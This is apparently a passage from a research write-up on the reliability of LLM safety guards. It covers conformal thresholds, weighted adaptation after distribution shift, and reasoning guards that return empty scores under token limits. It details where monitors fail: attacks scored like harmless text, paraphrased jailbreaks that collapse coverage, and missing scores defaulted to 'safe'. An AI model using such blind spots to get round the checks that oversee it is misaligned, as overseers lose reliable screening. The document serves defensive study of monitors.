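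A more basic limit is that this monitor cannot detect the confident misses that Biswas describes, because attacks that a guard scores just like harmless text don't change the distribution of its scores.

Ordinary variety in harmless traffic triggers false alarms. Leong tested one small classifier on a harmless mixture of general chat, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a sample of the same mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong had already removed harmless prompts that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing, so unfiltered traffic could cause more false alarms.

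### Adapting after an alarm

After the alarm, the operator can use *weighted conformal prediction* to correct the conformal threshold without collecting new labels. This method gives more weight to the old calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. If a kind of prompt is three times as common as before, its examples count three times as much.

The weights have to be estimated, so Leong trained a simple classifier to tell old inputs from new ones using each guard's internal embeddings, and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four guards, the classifier separated old from new perfectly. No old example was classified as resembling the new traffic, so every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the adaptation did almost nothing.

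A common diagnostic would have hidden the failure. The effective sample size is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 300 examples all weighted 0.1, the effective sample size is 30² / 3 = 300, the highest possible value. Here it meant that the method had collapsed, although practitioners usually worry when this number is low.

Leong measured the effect on *coverage*, the share of inputs whose correct label is among the labels the method considers plausible. The target was 90%. On paraphrased harmful prompts, Llama Guard 3's coverage fell from 89% to about 18%, and weighting raised it only to 19%. For the one small classifier that avoided the collapse, weighting raised coverage from about 40% to 79%.

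Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights raised coverage on public collections of real jailbreak prompts from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma. These gains need some caution because the calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones all counted as harmful, a change this kind of weighting isn't designed to handle. Leong also did not measure how often the method abstained, which matters because a method that always treats both labels as plausible has perfect coverage but sends every case to a person.

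### Missing scores that look like real ones

Sometimes a guard produces no score. To save money, operators may limit the number of tokens a reasoning guard can use. If the guard uses them all on reasoning, its reply is empty, and the surrounding software may fill in a default value.

Leong asked three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to rate the risk of 100 prompts. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of them returned a valid score. With 500 tokens, they returned 299 valid scores out of 300 and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. In an earlier experiment, Leong's software had treated empty replies as "unsafe", which produced false alarms. Software with the opposite default would let every attack through and record it as safe.

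Failures caused by less extreme token limits can be harder to notice. With o3, half of the simple harmless prompts got a valid score at 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with adversarial text attached needed 117 tokens to reach the same rate. At a limit of 80 tokens, the fitted curve implies valid scores for nearly all the harmless prompts, while only 13% of the harmful ones got one. An operator who tested the system on ordinary inputs would have found nothing wrong. However, the harmful prompts also differed in length and content, and Leong measured this only for o3. Leong recommends treating an empty reply as a failure of the monitor, so that a missing score is never recorded as a confident verdict.
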